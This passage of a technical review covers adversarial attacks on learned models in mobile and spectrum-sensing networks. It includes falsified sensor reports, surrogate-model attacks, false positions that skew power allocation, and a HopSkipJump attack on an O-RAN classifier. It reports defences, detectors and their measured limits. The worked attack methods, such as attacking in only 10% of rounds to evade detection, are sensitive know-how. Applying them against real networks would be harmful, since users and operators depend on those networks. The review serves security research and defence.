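The attacker may be able to infer the missing information from her own sensors. Suppose both actually measure 12, and she knows from experience that the honest sensors stay within 0.5 of that. The three honest readings then add up to at most 37.5. Her two false reports of 6 bring the total to at most 49.5, so the attack is again certain to work. The rejection limit protects the fusion centre only as long as she can infer little about the other readings from her own.

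The attacker has also relied on knowing that the model takes a mean, that the threshold is 10 and that there are five sensors. If the fusion centre uses the median instead, the result will be 11 or more whatever two numbers she sends. An attacker who wrongly assumes a mean would send 6.9 twice, and the attack would fail.

### Reports that work for many honest values

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, measured how much effectiveness an attack loses when it is designed for one set of unseen values but used against another. They studied vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different facts about the same people and compute a joint prediction without sharing their data. A bank and a finance company might estimate a customer's credit score this way. Each organisation controls only its own part of the input, much as each sensor in a group does.

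They looked for inputs from one participant that determine the joint result almost regardless of what the others supply. They tested each candidate input against many samples of the others' data, and it qualified if it produced the result the attacker wanted in at least 95% of them. This share is the average-damage formula above, computed over a set of samples instead of the full distribution.

Across six datasets, inputs designed for this purpose produced the wanted result for an average of 82% of the others' data. Ordinary adversarial inputs, made with the fast gradient sign method, did so for 42%, and random inputs for 43%. The ordinary adversarial inputs were therefore no better than chance at controlling results for data they hadn't been designed for, even though making them required access to the model's gradients.

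The attacker needed little information about the other participant's data. In one test, Pang and colleagues cut pictures of handwritten digits in half and gave the attacker the left halves. She also had 20 sample right halves and could see the joint predictions for them, but she had no access to the other participant's model. When she could change her left halves without limit, she turned 79% of them into inputs that met the 95% standard. When she had to keep each change within the normal variation of the data, she succeeded with 34%. Pang and colleagues also report that an attacker can succeed when she knows only the range of the other participant's inputs.

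None of these tests used a telecom model, and in most of them the attacker controlled about half of the input. An attacker who controls three phones out of 50 would have far less influence. But the experiments do show that an attacker's ignorance of the other values offers less protection than one might expect if the attacker can collect typical examples.

### Learning from visible decisions

An attacker who doesn't know the model can train a surrogate, but she may have to do so with only part of the input. Gajjar and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker has access to the data that the application inside the controller reads, and can use it to clone the application. They also prepare universal changes, which work for many inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each input within the controller's short reaction time.

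An attacker who controls only a few sensors knows their readings and may also see the fusion centre's final decisions. In *When Attackers Meet AI*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a surrogate model on pairs of readings and decisions to attack spectrum sensing. The attack requires the fusion centre's decisions to be visible, as they normally are in shared spectrum. It also requires the attacker's readings to be correlated with those of the honest sensors, which is plausible when all the sensors are listening for the same transmitter.

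Such a surrogate learns what the fusion centre usually decides when the attacker's sensors show particular values, not the centre's actual rule. If the honest sensors measure something unrelated to what the attacker's sensors measure, the surrogate has nothing to learn from.

Even an accurate surrogate can mislead the attacker, because she may have little influence over the decisions it predicts. Suppose five sensors each vote "busy" or "free", each is right 90% of the time independently of the others, and the fusion centre follows the majority. The attacker controls one sensor. A surrogate that always predicts the fusion centre will agree with that sensor's true reading is right about 90% of the time. But a false vote changes the outcome only when the other four votes are evenly split, which happens about 5% of the time. The surrogate is accurate because all five sensors observe the same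 transmitter, and a false vote from hers doesn't change what the others observe.

Luo and colleagues let their attacker act only when the surrogate's past predictions reach a set accuracy, usually 85%, which the one-sensor surrogate above would meet. They acknowledge that their attack is likely to fail under a majority rule unless most of the sensors are hostile. They also found that success varied with the sensors' locations and warn that it may differ with other data.

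Learning also takes time. In the experiments, most surrogates took around 500 rounds of sensing to stabilise. At 30 seconds per round, that is a little over four hours, during which the fusion centre's rule and the surroundings should not change too much.

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) describes an attacker with no sensor inside the system. She can't read the base station's internal records, but she can listen to its transmissions and estimate which resource blocks are free. She uses these estimates to train a surrogate model and learn when to jam the radio channel. The surrogate captures patterns in the base station's scheduling without reproducing its exact policy. That policy stayed fixed while she trained against it, so an operator who updates the model regularly might make what she learned out of date.

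An attacker can also use visible output to infer the values on other people's channels. If the fusion centre in the five-sensor example published its mean, the attacker could multiply it by five and subtract her own two reports to get the sum of the three honest ones. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes the same approach for models that publish a confidence score. A participant who knows the model sets up equations in which the unseen features are the unknowns, then solves for those features or at least narrows the range of their possible values.

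A yes-or-no announcement reveals less, but an attacker can combine several to narrow down the honest sum. If her reports total 13 and the fusion centre announces "free", she learns that the honest sum is below 37. If she raises her total to 15 in the next round and hears "busy", the honest sum is at least 35. This works only while the honest readings stay steady, and each test is a false report that somebody might notice.

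An attacker who doesn't know the model can try to infer the unseen values from the ones she has. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024), another survey, notes that the success of one such attack depended on how strongly the known and unknown features were correlated. Mobile networks contain many such correlations, since nearby sensors pick up signals from the same transmitters and neighbouring cells serve the same crowds.

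### A scheduler attacked with incomplete information

Le and colleagues applied the worst-case approach to a telecom model. A base station with several antennas can serve several phones on the same frequency at once if their signals don't interfere too much. Finding the best group takes too long when there are many phones, so researchers have trained models to choose one. Le and colleagues attacked an openly available model of this kind, which uses reinforcement learning.

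The model's input contains each phone's channel, the data rate the phone could reach now and the average rate it has received so far. One neural network proposes a few groups of phones, another scores them, and the scheduler serves the group with the highest score.

Le and colleagues assume that the attackers control some of the phones and have a complete copy of the trained model, but don't know the other phones' channels or data rates. The attackers falsify their own phones' channel information, either in their reports or by altering the reference signal from which the base station estimates the channel. Le and colleagues justify the assumption that attackers have the model as a worst case for which operators should prepare, and don't claim that stealing it is easy.

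The attackers can also use the stolen model to roughly estimate the other phones' values, which they can't observe. To rescale their inputs, models of this type store the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that each input had during training. The attackers assume that a victim's value lies between $\mu - k\sigma$ and $\mu + k\sigma$, where they choose $k$.

They then look for false values that give every group containing a victim a low score, whatever the victims' real values are within the range. The calculation carries the range through the neural network, layer by layer, to get an upper limit on each score, then adjusts the false values to lower that limit. In a simplified example, the score might be $5 + 2v - 3a$, where $v$ is a victim's value between 1 and 2 and $a$ is the attacker's. The score can't exceed $9 - 3a$, so the attacker would choose the largest $a$ allowed. In a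 real neural network, the calculated limit is usually higher than any score that can occur, and the gap grows as the range widens.

The attackers need to do this only once. They then send the same false values for the whole attack.

Le and colleagues compared their new method with two simpler attacks. In the noise attack, hostile phones send random channel values, which requires no knowledge of the model. In the sampling attack, the attackers have the same copy of the model and the same ranges as in the new method, but optimise their false values against 100 random samples of the victims' possible values. This resembles the probability approach, while the new method follows the worst-case approach.

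In a simulation with eight phones, four of them hostile, the sampling attack cut the victims' data rate from 88.5 megabytes per second to about 52.3. The worst-case method cut it to about 26.6, a loss of 70%. With 16 phones, eight of them hostile, the worst-case method cut the rate by 46%.

An attacker could do part of this harm without any knowledge of the model. In the eight-phone network, random noise made the learned scheduler perform about as badly as one that picks phones at random. Le and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained to withstand hostile input. In tests of different settings, the victims' chance of being served was 17.5% under noise, 15.7% under the sampling attack and 13.8% under the worst-case method. The 70% figure therefore reflects both control of half the phones and knowledge of the model, and only the comparison with noise isolates the effect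 of that knowledge.

A single hostile phone among 16 had a much smaller effect. The paper's summary reports a loss of up to 9.5%, but the results section gives 9.5% as the additional reduction compared with noise. The attack grew stronger as the number of hostile phones rose, partly because each extra phone removed some unknown values from the calculation. In this model, attackers who control more phones therefore need to know less.

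The method had a clear advantage over sampling only when the attackers assumed a fairly narrow range for the victims, with $k$ up to 1.5. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 13% of them lie outside a range of that width, so the worst-case calculation leaves out unusual victims.

The simulation also covered only half a second (500 time slots of one millisecond each), in which a phone moving at the average speed of 2.8 metres per second travels 1.4 metres. Le and colleagues expect the same false values to keep working as victims move around, but so short a test can't show whether they would still work after several minutes.

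## What can a few compromised radio sensors do to a shared decision?

Spectrum sensing is a simpler target than a scheduler because the fusion centre announces only whether the channel is busy or free. The main evidence also comes from conditions closer to a real network, since Luo and colleagues, whose surrogate model the previous section described, tested their attack on signal strengths recorded from television channels.

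### How several sensors make one decision

In the television bands, the main user of a channel is a broadcaster. If the fusion centre wrongly announces "free", other devices interfere with the broadcast, while a wrong "busy" leaves the channel unused.

Many sensors are energy detectors, which Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, consider attractive because they are so simple. An energy detector takes $T$ samples of the radio signal and averages their energy:

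$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x(t)|^2$$

If nobody is transmitting, $E$ contains only noise. A transmission adds energy, so a high $E$ suggests that the channel is busy. The method works for any kind of signal, but choosing the threshold requires a good estimate of the noise.

One sensor can easily miss a broadcaster, for instance because a building blocks the signal. Sensors elsewhere may still receive it, so combining results from several sensors leads to fewer mistakes. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive and Intelligent Wireless Networks* (Yi and Liang, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In hard fusion, each sensor sends a single bit, "busy" or "free". In soft fusion, it sends more detail, such as the energy reading, which allows better decisions but uses more radio capacity.

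The rule for combining bits determines what a single hostile sensor can do. Under an OR rule, the fusion centre declares a channel busy if any sensor reports it busy, so one sensor can block a free channel for everyone but can't hide a broadcast that an honest sensor has detected. Under an AND rule, all sensors must report "busy", so one sensor can hide any broadcast but can't block a free channel on its own.

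A fusion centre can also learn its rule from past readings. Luo and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates "busy" from "free" examples by the widest margin. In its simplest form it computes a weighted sum:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the reading of sensor $j$, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A positive $s$ means "busy". Sensors with large weights have more influence on the answer.

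### False sensing reports and the older defences

In spectrum sensing data falsification, also called a Byzantine attack, sensors send false reports to a fusion centre. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes two motives. A malicious sensor aims to make the centre judge a free channel busy or a busy channel free. A greedy sensor keeps reporting "busy" so that other users leave and its owner has the channel to itself.

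An attacker without access to a sensor can also interfere with sensing by transmitting while a device listens, which Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) studied in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*. The device accurately measures the energy it receives, which includes the attacker's signal, but the attacker can't choose the exact value it records.

Luo and colleagues sort the older defences against false reports into three families. Statistical defences flag sensors whose reports are outliers or don't vary with the others as expected. Learned defences classify each sensor's history as normal or suspicious. One of these, double-sided neighbour distance, flags a history that is too far from all others or too close to another, since colluding sensors may send nearly identical reports. Reputation defences give each sensor a trust score based on its record and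 give less weight to reports from sensors with low scores.

According to Luo and colleagues, these defences mostly assume that an attacker follows a fixed pattern, such as falsifying reports with a preset probability. They also assume that honest sensors keep behaving as they did during training, but real signals can change. In a public dataset from Atlanta, the strength of one television channel ranged from −45 to −100 dBm across 5,282 places. In the team's recordings, the distribution of signal strengths changed from one 20-hour period to the next. A defence therefore has to tolerate considerable variation in honest reports, and an attacker may be able to hide false reports within it.

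### Learning, evaluation and beating

The team's attack, published in 2019, is called Learning-Evaluation-Beating after its three stages. The attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ sensors and knows only their readings and the announced decisions, not the fusion rule or the defence.

In the learning stage, the attacker trains six small surrogate models because she can't know in advance which type will best imitate the fusion centre. She updates all six after every round.

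In the evaluation stage, the attacker selects the model that has predicted the decisions best so far. If even that model falls below the 85% accuracy mentioned earlier, her sensors report their true readings. This avoids attacks that would probably fail and helps her sensors build a good reputation.

In the beating stage, she looks for the smallest change that flips the selected model's answer. If $\mathbf{a}$ holds her true readings, $S$ is the selected model and $D$ is the set of changes that keep her reports within a plausible range, she solves

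$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \in D} \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad S(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \neq S(\mathbf{a})$$

The search is fast because higher energy readings generally indicate "busy" and lower ones "free". The attacker therefore knows which way to move her readings and only has to find out how far.

Changes calculated this way flip her surrogate's decision, but the honest sensors can still outweigh hers at the real fusion centre. Suppose 20 sensors have equal weights and each reads 2 dB above the threshold. To flip the decision, the attacker must lower the total by more than 40 dB. That means just over 5 dB per sensor if she controls eight, and more than 13 dB per sensor if she controls three. But a surrogate trained on her own sensors may place the boundary at the threshold, so that lowering each reading by just over 2 dB appears to be enough. With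 eight sensors, that would lower the total by about 16 dB, which is too little to flip the real decision.

The attack works if the honest readings are already close to the decision boundary, or if the fusion centre gives the attacker's sensors high weights. Luo and colleagues think both happen in practice, because changing signals make honest sensors give conflicting readings, and hostile sensors that often match the final decision gain influence over it.

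### How often the attack worked

Luo and colleagues placed 20 cheap television receivers at a university building, 12 indoors on three floors and eight outside. The receivers recorded 22 channels for 100 hours, with one averaged reading every 30 seconds. The team trained the fusion centre on the first five hours of data and replayed the rest with some sensors under the attacker's control. They tested eight defences separately: four statistical, three learned and one based on reputation.

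Two ratios measure the result. The attack success ratio is the share of attempted attacks that produced a wrong decision. The overall disruption ratio is the share of all rounds, including those without an attack, in which an attack produced a wrong decision. If an attacker attacks in half of all rounds and succeeds in 80% of those, the success ratio is 80% and the disruption ratio is 40%.

The paper's summary reports a success ratio of "up to 82%". This figure excludes every round in which the attacker considered her surrogate too inaccurate to attack with. The paper also reports a higher ratio. With eight hostile sensors, the success ratio ranged from 71% to 90% depending on the defence, and disruption ranged from 45% to 80%.

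How the results vary with $m$ is clearest from the disruption ratio:

| Hostile sensors out of 20 | Reputation defence | Double-sided neighbour distance | Average of eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 29% | 44% | 34% |
| 7 | 38% | 47% | 42% |
| 8 | 45% | 80% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 72% |

Two or three hostile sensors caused noticeable harm, but the most striking results required at least 40% of the sensors. Luo and colleagues don't explain why the average jumps by 21 percentage points between seven and eight sensors, though it may partly reflect which sensors they happened to draw. In another test, five outdoor sensors disrupted 43% of rounds, while five indoor ones disrupted 17%.

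In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) also found that the share of hostile sensors matters most. They analysed hard fusion mathematically and concluded that the best attack doesn't require knowing how reliable each sensor is.

The learning-based attack caused hardly more wrong decisions than the best older attack. Against a support vector machine with no extra defence, eight hostile sensors using the new attack disrupted 85% of rounds, while three older attacks disrupted 73%, 76% and 84%. The new attack was more selective, with a success ratio of 95%. Luo and colleagues did not report how well the older attacks worked against the eight defences, so their results don't show how much learning helps an attacker get past those defences.

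### Limiting the influence of every group

Luo and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't try to identify the hostile sensors. It limits how easily any group of sensors can flip the decision, whether or not the group looks suspicious. They define a group's influence $I$ as the share of changes to its reports that would flip the decision:

$$I(G) = \frac{\text{number of changed reports from } G \text{ that flip the decision}}{\text{number of changed reports from } G \text{ tried}}$$

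The fusion centre compares this influence with a limit that depends on the number of sensors in the group, $|G|$:

$$\text{limit}(G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c_1(|G|-n/2)}} - c_2\sum_{j \in G} d_j$$

If the influence reaches the limit, the fusion centre reduces the group's weight to the limit. The first term is small for small groups and rises to one half when the group contains half of all sensors. The second term lowers the limit for sensors whose behaviour has changed since training. It uses $d_j$, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a sensor's training readings and its recent ones. If 40% of the training readings and 70% of the recent ones are below −80 dBm, the gap at that point is 0.3. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strict the two terms are.

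With 20 sensors, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 0.05$, the limit is about 1% for one unchanged sensor and 27% for eight. If each of the eight has a $d_j$ of 0.3, the limit for the group falls to about 15%. An honest sensor also loses weight if its surroundings change. Luo and colleagues accept this because the sensor's training data no longer describe it well.

The paper recommends the constants $c_1 = 0.05$ and $c_2 = 0.5$ after one experiment, then swaps the two values in the next. With the recommended values, a single unchanged sensor could have an influence of 39%, which contradicts the paper's requirement that very small groups have almost no influence. The paper doesn't make clear which pair produced its main results.

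Those results combine the limit with a reputation defence:

| Hostile sensors out of 20 | Wrong decisions without the limit | Wrong decisions with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 5% |
| 6 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 45% | 9.5% |

The limit removed a little over three quarters of the disruption, though the paper's summary gives the reduction as up to 80%. With eight hostile sensors, almost one decision in ten was still wrong. The limit also quadrupled the error rate in normal operation, although from a very low level. At one round every 30 seconds, that adds about 17 wrong decisions a day on each channel.

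The defence also takes a lot of computation, because 20 sensors can form more than a million groups. Luo and colleagues found almost no further benefit from checking groups of more than four sensors, and there are only 6,195 groups of four or fewer.

The limit had a smaller lead over other defences when it was used alone. It reduced disruption from 85% to 27%, while four earlier defences reduced it to between 31% and 38%. One of the four, apparently double-sided neighbour distance, reduced it to 36%, but in the main experiment the same method allowed 80% disruption with the same number of hostile sensors. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the ranking of the defences is uncertain.

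### Reports that land too close to the boundary

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change leaves a trace, because the altered reports end up just across the boundary between "busy" and "free". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics*, built a detector on this observation. For a straight boundary, the distance of a set of reports $\mathbf{x}$ is

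$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|_2}$$

In the example with 20 equal sensors, true readings 2 dB above the threshold have a distance of about 8.9. If an attack moves the mean to 0.05 dB below the threshold, the distance is about 0.2.

Honest readings are sometimes close to the boundary too, so a single small distance is weak evidence of an attack. The detector therefore collects the distances from a group of rounds, normally 25, and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare them with the distances seen in training. It raises an alarm if the difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The fusion centre in this study used a neural network, whose boundary isn't straight. Zhao and colleagues used signal theory to estimate the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, then searched along that line.

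The tests again used television signals from 20 places on a university campus. With seven hostile sensors attacking in every round, the detector recognised 97% to 99% of attacked groups and raised false alarms on under 1% of normal ones. It recognised 80% of attacked groups when only three sensors were hostile.

The detector needs much more time if the attacker doesn't attack in every round:

| Share of rounds attacked | Detected from 25 rounds (12.5 minutes) | From 100 rounds (50 minutes) | From 200 rounds (100 minutes) |
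|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 48.5% | 96% |
| 50% | 27.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who falsifies her reports in 10% of rounds would cause about 120 wrong decisions a day and almost always escape detection, although Zhao and colleagues point out that rare attacks do little harm. She would make 288 attempts a day, and the estimate assumes that 42% of them succeed, as in the team's standard attack.

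Zhao and colleagues criticise the influence limit for the computation it requires and its effect on sensing. Their own method doesn't change the fusion centre's decisions, but it doesn't correct the false ones or identify the hostile sensors either. An operator would have to combine it with a method that does.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't disguise her reports by giving them normal distances, because she would need the weights and the honest sensors' readings to calculate a distance. She would need them to calculate an exact distance in a particular round, but the detector compares distributions over many rounds, so approximate distances might be good enough. She can also estimate honest readings from her own if they are correlated. Zhao and colleagues tested five ways of generating false reports, none of which was designed to imitate normal distances.

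### Connected objects and newer sensing models

In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the same group extended the attack from radio sensors to connected devices in general. They simulated 20 devices whose readings came from two bell-shaped distributions, one for each possible answer, and used a support vector machine to combine the readings into a decision. When eight of the devices were hostile, up to 83% of attacks succeeded.

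This is weaker evidence than the television experiment because the data are artificial. The team also suggested defences, such as keeping the decision secret, but tested none of them. The attack's success rate depended on how confident the surrogate had to be before the attacker acted. It was 83% with a threshold of 0.7 and 72% with 0.75. The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher threshold leads to more attacks or fewer.

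Sensing models have changed since then. Yi and Liang describe graph neural networks that learn how sensors' readings relate to one another, transformers that weigh all sensors' reports together, and large models pre-trained on many kinds of radio signal. In some designs, a sensor reports a short list of features that a neural network has learned to extract, instead of its energy reading. In Yi and Liang's simulation with six sensors and very weak signals, such a system detected 99.5% of transmissions, while energy detectors with a majority vote detected 26%.

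Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of the Learning-Evaluation-Beating attack, the influence limit or the distance detector on these newer models. The success rates above therefore apply only to older fusion methods and to data from one or two campus installations.

Some newer designs could make the defences harder to apply. Yi and Liang describe systems in which all sensors transmit at once and their signals add up in the air, so the fusion centre receives only a weighted sum. This saves radio capacity, but a defence that relies on each sensor's history would have no individual reports to examine. Graph networks might help, because they can predict what a sensor should report from its neighbours' readings and flag a sensor that deviates.

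Recent security research has mostly studied related problems. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) covers poisoning, in which hostile devices send harmful updates while a shared sensing model is in training. Its defence doesn't require most devices to be honest, but the fusion centre needs a small set of clean data. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) examines sensors that learn from their neighbours to recognise unusual signals, and finds that cooperation can also spread contaminated data.

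*Feasible but Not Safe* (2026) is the closest recent test of false live reports, though it concerns a different task. In it, a graph neural network on a server uses reports from radio access points to assign them communication and sensing jobs. After an attack with false interference values, 12% of the resulting plans were physically impossible. The server had corrected the plans to fit its rules, but it had applied those rules to the false values. When the server compared each access point's reported interference with the group's median, it identified the attacker with 99.5% accuracy, and the share of impossible plans fell to 4%.

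## What can a few user devices do?

The sensors in the previous section all listen for the same transmitter, whereas a phone mostly reports its own signal, traffic or position. A false report may therefore harm only the attacker's phone, which the network misjudges and serves badly. Other users suffer if the model uses the report to divide a shared resource, such as transmit power, or if the operator later trains a model on the report.

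Apruzzese and colleagues examined both situations in 2022. Their "myopic" attacker controls only her own phones and has to guess what to change. Their six case studies are still the broadest set of experiments on this kind of attacker, and several produced weak results.

### Six rebuilt models

The team had no access to a 5G network that uses learned models, so it rebuilt six published models from public data. It then changed the recorded raw data in ways a phone's owner could have caused and recomputed the features. A longer packet, for instance, also needs a new checksum. Because the attacker can only guess, the team tried most changes at several strengths.

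| Task | Model | Data | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort traffic for slices | Random forest | 5.5 million real traffic records | Traffic of 6 among almost 300 computers |
| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Random forest | 27,000 simulated records | Signal power, packets or bytes of her own phone |
| Predict channel quality from past reports | Recurrent neural network | 2,400 real reports | One report a minute from her own phone |
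| Recognise a signal's modulation | Random forest and deep neural network | 120,000 simulated signals | 25 to 100 of a signal's 256 values |
| Allocate transmit power | Deep neural network | 335,000 simulated layouts | Position of 1 or 2 among 20 phones |
| Assign devices to slices | Deep neural network | 63,000 simulated records | Day and hour of use |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which compares features with thresholds one after another. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence step by step and keeps information from earlier steps.

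Only two of the datasets contain real measurements. One of them, used in the first case study, was recorded on a university's computer network before 5G existed, so the "user devices" in that study are campus computers.

### When the attacker mainly misleads the network about herself

The first model separates active use from background traffic so that the network can put active users in a better slice. Its accuracy was 99%, but over 95% of the records were background traffic, so labelling every record as background would give an accuracy above 95%. The F1 score for active connections, 0.81, is more informative.

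The attacker adds up to 300 random bytes to each packet that her six computers send. The model's performance falls sharply for three of the computers and hardly changes for the other three. She can't tell in advance which devices will be useful for the attack.

These wrong answers concerned only her own connections. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that other users could still be harmed, because the network uses the model's answers to divide its resources, but they did not simulate that division. Poor service on her own phone could also trigger the contract penalties mentioned earlier, but they left estimating that cost for later work.

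The second model predicts a phone's channel quality from 16 other measurements, so the phone can report it less often. Without an attack, 95% of its predictions were correct after rounding to the nearest whole number. The team first replaced the reported signal power with random values from elsewhere in the dataset, and accuracy dropped considerably. Increasing only the number of packets or only the number of bytes had no effect, even at ten times the feature's standard deviation.

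Increasing packets and bytes together reduced accuracy, but small increases did more damage than large ones. Apruzzese and colleagues call this almost counterintuitive and don't explain it. A possible reason is that, in a random forest, a larger change can push a record past another threshold and onto a branch whose prediction happens to be closer to the truth.

Two defences worked well here. Adversarial training, in which the operator adds altered examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data, stopped most of the damage. Feature removal, in which the operator retrains the model without the features that the attacker can change, stopped all of it. Neither defence reduced normal performance by more than about 1%.

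The team designed each defence for the attack it then faced, an advantage that a real operator might lack. False signal power values could mislead the model, yet it performed only slightly worse after the team removed signal power from its inputs, so the remaining features must have carried much of the same information. Features in data from many kinds of real phones might overlap less.

The third model predicts the next channel quality report from the previous 30 and keeps learning while it runs. The reports came from a commercial operator's 5G network, which received them once a second. The team trained the model on the first ten minutes of a recording and attacked it during the next ten. Once a minute, the phone sent either the lowest possible value or a value within 3 points of the true one.

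The low values increased the accumulated error far more than the small deviations did. Ten false reports are fewer than 2% of the 600 in ten minutes, but each stays in the model's input for 30 predictions, so false reports are part of the input for about half of all predictions. They also influence what the model learns. The team tested no defence and thought it would be hard to find one that didn't reduce normal accuracy.

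This evidence comes from two recordings, one of a stationary phone and one of a phone in a car. Each recording had its own model, so the experiment couldn't show any harm to other phones.

The fourth case study concerns modulation recognition at the base station. The attacker can disturb the signal she sends, but she can't choose the exact values the base station measures, so the team altered 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen values out of 256. As a worst case, it also altered the 25 values that mattered most to the model, which a phone's owner could hardly do on purpose.

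The attacks damaged the deep neural network more than the random forest, although strong random changes defeated both. On this dataset, the random forest was also more accurate without an attack, at 82% compared with 72%. An earlier white-box attack by Usama and colleagues (2021) did much more damage to the neural network, but it assumed that the attacker knew the model completely and could freely change every value. Apruzzese and colleagues did not test a defence for this task.

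### How the attack can spread through retraining

Operators regularly update models with new data because people's habits change. In the slicing case, the team replaced some of the six computers' training records with altered ones, retrained the model and tested it on everyone's original traffic. The test measured harm to users whose data the attacker had never touched.

Replacing a quarter of the six computers' records made little difference. The whole network's performance began to fall only once the team had replaced at least half of them.

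The paper describes the six computers as about 5% of the network's hosts, but its appendix gives almost 300 hosts, of which six would be 2%. The relevant figure for training is the computers' share of the traffic, which the paper puts at no more than 5%. Half of their records would then be at most about 2.5% of the training data. Because influence depends on traffic, an attacker would have less of it with six quiet phones than with six busy ones.

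The team also tried defensive distillation, in which a second model learns to reproduce the first model's answers, including how confident they are. This didn't stop the attack during operation or training. According to the paper, it slightly improved the model's normal accuracy, with a ratio of old to new accuracy of 0.97. But the original accuracy was 99%, so that ratio would put the new accuracy above 100%. The ratio may refer to the F1 score instead.

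### One false position and four worse connections

The fifth case study gives the clearest evidence that one device can harm others. Four base stations serve five phones each. All 20 phones report their positions, and a neural network uses these positions to set how much power each base station allocates to each phone.

A phone that reports being far away seems to need more power from the base station. Suppose a base station divides 10 units of power between two phones so that both receive equally strong signals. Both phones are 100 metres away, so each gets 5 units. One phone then falsely reports that it is 200 metres away. If a signal weakens with the square of the distance, that phone appears to need four times as much power as the other, so the base station gives it 8 units and the other phone 2.

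If the channel gain and noise both equal one, the data rate per hertz is $\log_2(1+p)$, where $p$ is the power. The attacker's rate rises from 2.58 to 3.17, while the other phone's falls from 2.58 to 1.58. The other phone loses more than the attacker gains because each added unit of power raises the rate by less than the one before.

The simulation showed the same imbalance. One of the 20 phones was made to look as if it were moving away from its base station in eight steps, without leaving its cell. Its spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, rose by about 3%. The other four phones in the cell lost between 3% and 20% of theirs, and the spectral efficiency of phones in neighbouring cells changed slightly.

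The team then added a second attacker in another cell. Both attackers did better than the honest phones around them, but the average for a cell could fall or rise a little. The two cells without an attacker got worse.

Apruzzese and colleagues compare this with an earlier attack by Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson on the same neural network. That attacker changed all 20 positions, but only by centimetres. She could reduce spectral efficiency by up to 60% with full knowledge of the model and by up to 20% without it. Apruzzese and colleagues were surprised that one phone could cause a loss similar to that 20%. But their figure is the loss of the worst-hit phone, and their attacker could claim a much larger movement, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

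In this attack, the neural network calculated a suitable allocation for the positions it received, but one of them was false. Adversarial training can't correct this, because the right allocation depends on a true position that the network never receives.

The operator would have to check the positions instead. Apruzzese and colleagues expect this to stop the attack. However, they warn that the checks would be expensive, that attackers have broken such checks before, and that the extra work could cancel the benefit of using a learned model.

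### A model that phones couldn't influence

The sixth model also assigns slices, but from a description of the requested service instead of the traffic. Its eight features include the permitted delay, the packet loss rate and the type of device. The myopic attacker can choose only when to use her phone. The team tried every combination of day and hour, and none changed the slice the model assigned.

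Apruzzese and colleagues call the model secure by design against this attacker. Its protection depends on the operator setting all the other features. One of these is the type of device, and the team did not test a phone that misstates its type. The simulated task was also easy, since the model classified every normal record correctly.

An insider who could change the permitted delay reduced the model's accuracy, even with small changes. Changes to the packet loss rate alone had no effect. Adversarial training gave little protection against the insider.

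Removing both features stopped the attacker completely but cut normal accuracy from 100% to about 67%. Feature removal barely reduced performance in channel-quality prediction, however, so an operator has to measure the loss separately for each model.

The paper concludes that five of the six systems can be broken. One of the five is the channel-quality model, which was unaffected by two of the four kinds of change and was protected by both defences. Several operators told the team that the attacks were feasible, but the team did not test any operator's own model. In five of the six cases, it tested only one type of model.

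### A phone that pretends to need a better cell

In the O-RAN traffic-steering loop described at the start, a phone that appears to have poor service can cause its own handover. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical phone that has excellent service but appears to have poor service. The network would make needless handovers, and its staff might start to ignore the repeated alerts.

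They used an early version of the O-RAN Software Community's software, in which a random forest labels each phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. A simple rule then uses the labels to pick out unusual phones. Engineers had labelled the training data by applying fixed limits to the KPIs.

The attack, called HopSkipJump, needs only the model's answers. It starts with one poor signal and one excellent signal and searches between them for the point where the answer changes. If signal power were the only feature, with −120 dBm poor and −80 dBm excellent, it would try −100 dBm first. If the model answered "poor", it would try −90 dBm next, and so on. With several features, it also estimates which direction leads across the boundary between the two answers and adjusts the signal in that direction.

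Habler and colleagues showed one result, in which the random forest labelled a signal "poor" although it was "excellent" by the engineers' limits. The attack exploited a difference between those limits and the boundary that the model had learned from them. The operator could detect such a signal by also checking it against the original limits.

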